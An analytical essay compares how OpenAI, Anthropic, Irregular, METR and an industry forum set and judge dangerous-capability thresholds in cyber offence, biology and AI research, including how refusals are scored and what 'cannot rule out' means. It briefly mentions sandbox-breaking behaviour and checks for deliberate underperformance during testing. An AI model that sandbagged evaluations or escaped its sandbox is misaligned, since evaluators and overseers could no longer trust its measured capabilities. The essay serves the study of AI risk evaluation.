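Much of the evidence that Astra meets this threshold comes from long individual sessions. OpenAI's experts had Astra, with up to 64 subordinate agents, try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections after 29 hours, and adapted it to the official release in another 12. It went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI describes these as individual successes and gives no success rate.

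It makes sense to accept one success here because an attack on a browser is a piece of software. Once it works reliably, a criminal can use it against many people who have the same version, without the model having to succeed again. Taking over a company's network is different because an attacker must repeat much of the work for each company.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber benchmark, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical threshold is about hardened targets, that result alone would have suggested a level below Critical. However, Irregular and OpenAI used different targets and may have defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI evidently gave more weight to its own successes, which is right under a rule based on whether the model can do something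 at all.

The card is less informative about the threshold for AI research. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for "High" capability, the level below Critical, but the accompanying text doesn't give the threshold.

### Refusals that count as right answers

The biology tests do have numerical thresholds. In four of them, OpenAI checks whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and compares the model's score with human experts' scores. Three of the thresholds are estimates of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. The fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

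| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passes two of the four thresholds on its plain scores and three if refusals count as right answers. The third threshold is for the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 questions about things people normally learn only by doing the work. Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and 6 wrong answers. To reach the threshold of 48, it would have needed to correctly answer 10 of the 16 questions it refused or evaded.

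If Astra had guessed at random among the four options on those 16 questions, its expected score would have been 70%, which is below the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Doing the same on the tacit-knowledge test would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is above the threshold.

Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit on the model's knowledge, which is useful when a developer is deciding whether to add safeguards. But it is a poor way to compare models, because a model that refuses more often can score higher without having more knowledge. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to the model's safety training.

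For the more advanced "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra. On one test, about how mutations change a protein's function, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI used the higher score. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of the four tests that OpenAI is keeping for this level.

A very low score can be misleading too. In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to find the one protein in each set of five that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, although random guessing should be right 20% of the time. The model didn't know that only one answer was correct, so its score may reflect the instructions more than its knowledge of biology.

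### Comparison and judgment at Anthropic

Anthropic often publishes cyber scores as the share of targets on which a model succeeds. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's largest cyber test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. With that many flaws, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

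The measure of success can matter more than the number of targets. Mythos produced a complete working attack on 70.8% of a set of targets in the Firefox browser, and Opus 4.8 did so on 8.8%, according to R&D World. The blogger Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 later had almost as many partial successes on this test as Mythos but far fewer complete ones. On two other tests, Opus 5 did well against Mythos 5 with a budget of two hours but fell behind with six. An evaluator who counted partial successes or stopped at two hours would have judged the models similar.

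Anthropic's decisions about thresholds depend less on any one score. Its policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. In July, Anthropic had similarly noted that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, a model it had already released.

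The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's guide, calls this a relative assessment and lists it among three common approaches. One of the others tests for particular skills that attackers lack, and the other simulates a large part of an attack. A relative assessment doesn't require a success rate. But if evaluators misjudged the earlier model, they may misjudge the new one too, and a series of modest increases could eventually push a model past the threshold. According to the guide, small benchmark gains become harder to interpret as a model approaches a threshold.

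*Section 2*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, says the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research.

Critics find this approach hard to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi quotes results from a biology exercise in which people worked with Mythos 5.2. Of 16 participants in one scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agrees that the model is below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have put it above that threshold. Without that number, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close the model came to it.

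### Irregular's capability levels

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes a rule with a numerical threshold. An evaluator groups tests by difficulty, runs each test several times and calculates the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls below a rate the evaluator chose in advance, such as 10%. A separate analysis of possible attacks determines which levels are dangerous.

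Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has results on which to try this rule:

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures appear to be shares of challenges solved, while Irregular's rule uses shares of successful attempts, so the comparison is approximate. It still shows how much depends on the rate that the evaluator chooses:

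| Rule | Highest level for Sol | Highest level for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one challenge solved | Hard | Hard |
| 10% | Hard | Hard |
| 35% | None | Hard, though it fails Medium |
| 50% | None | Easy |

At a 10% threshold, the two models have the same capability level, even though Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges. At a 50% threshold, Astra reaches only Easy, and that label alone doesn't show that it solved 39% of the Hard challenges.

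The 35% rule gives an odd result because Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular's method works best if success falls steadily as difficulty rises, which requires people's difficulty ratings to match what models find difficult. Publishing the success rate at every level would avoid the problem.

The Elite level is also uncertain because it contains only seven challenges, and seven failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. Irregular would need about 29 different Elite challenges with no successes to be 95% confident that the rate was below 10%.

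### METR's 2024 protocol

In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published an example protocol that addresses this kind of uncertainty. If a developer's safety case depends on a model being below some threshold, the developer runs all the tasks and calculates a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer must either rerun all the tasks until the interval lies entirely below the threshold or treat the model as above it. Each rerun is another chance to pass by luck, so the calculation must correct for stopping early.

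Under that rule, if the threshold were 10% on Elite challenges, a developer would have to treat both Sol and Astra as above it. Irregular's rule places both models below Elite based on the same seven failures.

Under the protocol, the computing budget for each task should also be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it.

To calculate an overall score, METR grouped tasks by how long they take people, with each group's tasks about four times as long as those in the group before. The evaluator averages repeated runs of each task, then averages the tasks in each group. The sum of the group averages is *L*, which she converts to a time horizon in hours:

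*H* = 4^*L* / 60

METR illustrated the score with invented results, including these two models:

| Typical task length | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 8 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 32 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 128 hours | 0% | 20% |
| **Time horizon** | **8.2 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

Model C's horizon is almost three times as long as model D's, but only model D ever completes the longest tasks. METR's example of such a task is finding a weakness in a network, writing a program that spreads by exploiting it, and taking control of the network's machines. Irregular's 10% rule would reverse the ranking, placing model C at 8-hour tasks and model D at 128-hour tasks. METR's ranking is better for a company choosing an assistant, while Irregular's is better for an evaluator worried about attacks.

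METR suggested that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and called this a very conservative bound. The leading models of 2026 almost certainly have horizons far longer than one hour. METR's later time horizons come from a fitted curve instead of these group averages.

### Guidance on elicitation, and the rules side by side

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to run tests several times with varied prompts and to check whether low scores are due to refusals or deliberate underperformance. It also suggests testing versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions, perhaps with further training in the dangerous skill. Testers should put in as much effort as the relevant attackers realistically would, with some allowance for techniques invented after release.

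Its guidance also distinguishes three kinds of failure. Some come from a bad prompt or a faulty tool and are easy to fix, some are limitations that particular attackers might sometimes overcome, and some are real limits on the model's ability. This distinction is close to ranking contexts by an attacker's effort. The advice on repeated runs doesn't say how many are enough.

The table lists the main rules. None of these bodies explicitly endorses any of the four views, so the last column is an interpretation.

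| Body and rule | Attempts | What counts as crossing the line | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | Five per flaw, with results pooled | No separate threshold | One success is enough |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber threshold | No number in the definition | Attacks on many hardened systems | One success is enough, if repeated across systems |
| OpenAI, biology tests for High | 60 to 322 questions per test | Usually the score of an 80th-percentile expert | Reliability, with refusals set aside in the model's favour |
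| SecureBio, biology scores | Refused questions excluded | No threshold stated in OpenAI's card | What would happen if the model tried |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Several tests and expert exercises | Overall judgment | Depends on who is trying |
| Irregular, capability levels | Several per test | A preset rate such as 10% | Reliability, with a low threshold |
| METR, 2024 protocol | Repeated until the interval is below the threshold | Any remaining doubt | Reliability, with doubt counted against the model |
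| Frontier Model Forum | Several, with varied prompts | Often expert-level performance | Depends on who is trying |

Only OpenAI appears under two views. This may be justified, since a reusable attack on a browser and a conversation with a novice in a laboratory are different threats. But "High" and "Critical" sound like points on one scale, so a reader could easily assume that OpenAI measures them the same way in every field.

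### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and expert judgment. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it now believed Astra had reached that level.

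The two statements require different amounts of evidence. If a threshold were a success rate *t*, an evaluator could not rule out that a model had reached it as long as the upper end of her confidence interval was above *t*. To show that the model had reached it, she would need the lower end to be above *t*. The April record of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, three successes in ten, has an interval from 7% to 65%:

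| Threshold | Can she rule it out? | Has she shown that the model meets it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | Yes |
| 50% | No | No |
| 80% | Yes | No |

OpenAI's threshold has no *t*, so its announcement was a judgment and not a calculation. But a developer that strengthens its safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability still treats doubt as a reason for caution, much as METR's protocol did. It also has an incentive to test more, because it can relax those safeguards only with better evidence.

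Taken literally, the standard would be too easy to trigger. A few failures rule out very little, so a developer that had barely tested a model could never clear it, however weak it was. OpenAI avoids this by citing performance that was "strong enough" to raise the possibility. So the standard requires some positive evidence as well as uncertainty, but OpenAI doesn't say how much evidence.

Anthropic often words its findings so that the burden of proof falls on showing that a model has a capability, rather than on showing that it lacks one. It saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and said that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. A developer could truthfully say that it had seen no indication after running three tests or three thousand.

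The choice of wording could decide a close case. According to Zvi, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. If the threshold is a factor of 2, that estimate leaves open whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but Zvi thinks METR's estimate makes it impossible to say so with confidence. The estimate isn't decisive, because it concerned a different internal model, though Zvi considers that model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

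Developers also say they "treat" a model as having a capability, which lets them act without claiming to have proved that it does. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, and says laboratory studies with human participants may change that conclusion. This is more useful than "cannot rule out" alone, because readers learn what kind of evidence could change OpenAI's mind.
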